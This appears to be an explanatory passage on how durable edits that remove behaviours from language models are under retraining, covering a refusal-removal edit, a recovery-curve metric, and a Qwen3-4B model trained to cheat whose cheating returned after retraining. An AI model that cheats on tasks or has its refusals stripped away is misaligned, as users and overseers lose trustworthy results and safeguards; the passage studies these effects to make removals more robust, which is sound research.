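Fine-tuning undid about two thirds of the edit's effect on average, even though the data wasn't designed to restore refusals. RLHF undid almost none of it. Glass and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different data and settings, so the difference doesn't show that either method is safer.

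Inspecting the edited weights would not have revealed that refusal had returned. Fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed along the refusal direction, so the models were mostly refusing through a different mechanism. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports a smaller experiment with a different outcome. Training had corrupted a model's mechanism for the greater-than task, and three passes of retraining on the original data brought back much the same heads and feed-forward functions. The score therefore has to be measured again after retraining, whatever the edited components look like.

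The edit in the Glass study was about as wide as an edit can be, so changing both attention heads and feed-forward layers doesn't by itself make a removal durable. Because the study had no narrower edit for comparison, it can't show whether a joint edit lasts longer than a heads-only one in models such as Qwen3-14B. Most direct comparisons of joint and narrower edits still come from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

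A retraining test should be cheap, because the aim is to find out how easily the behaviour returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every edited model on the same 50 documents for five passes. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 training steps and rescales each reading:

recovery = (score now − score just after the edit) / (score before the edit − score just after the edit)

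It then averages the area under the recovery curve, counting each interval between readings equally. Suppose the behaviour has fully returned by step 64 after each of two edits, so a measurement at that step alone would not distinguish them. After the first edit, the behaviour is halfway back at step 1 and fully back at step 2, which gives an average of 0.86. After the second, it shows no recovery through step 16, is halfway back at step 32 and is fully back at step 64, which gives 0.14.

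The strength of the retraining also matters. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that small learning rates did not bring the behaviour back and large ones destroyed the model. With one training algorithm, the behaviour did not return for any removal method, so that result can't be used to judge how robust the methods were. The test should therefore include at least one version of the model that is known to recover the behaviour, and it should measure general ability after retraining too.

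Retraining should bring back some of the behaviour even after a perfect removal, because training can teach a model a behaviour it doesn't have. To test whether the preference for A is gone, one could retrain one copy of the edited model to favour A and another to favour B, using the same number of examples. If the first copy takes 4 steps to learn its preference and the second takes 40, some of the old preference probably survived the edit.

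He and colleagues tested durability by retraining the edited models on the data that had taught the bad behaviour and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. PEARL's edits lasted best in most settings. But in the Qwen3-4B cheating model, plain fine-tuning on correct answers held up better after a large amount of retraining on the cheating data, although PEARL had left less cheating at first. So the edit that removes the most bad behaviour at first won't always last longest.
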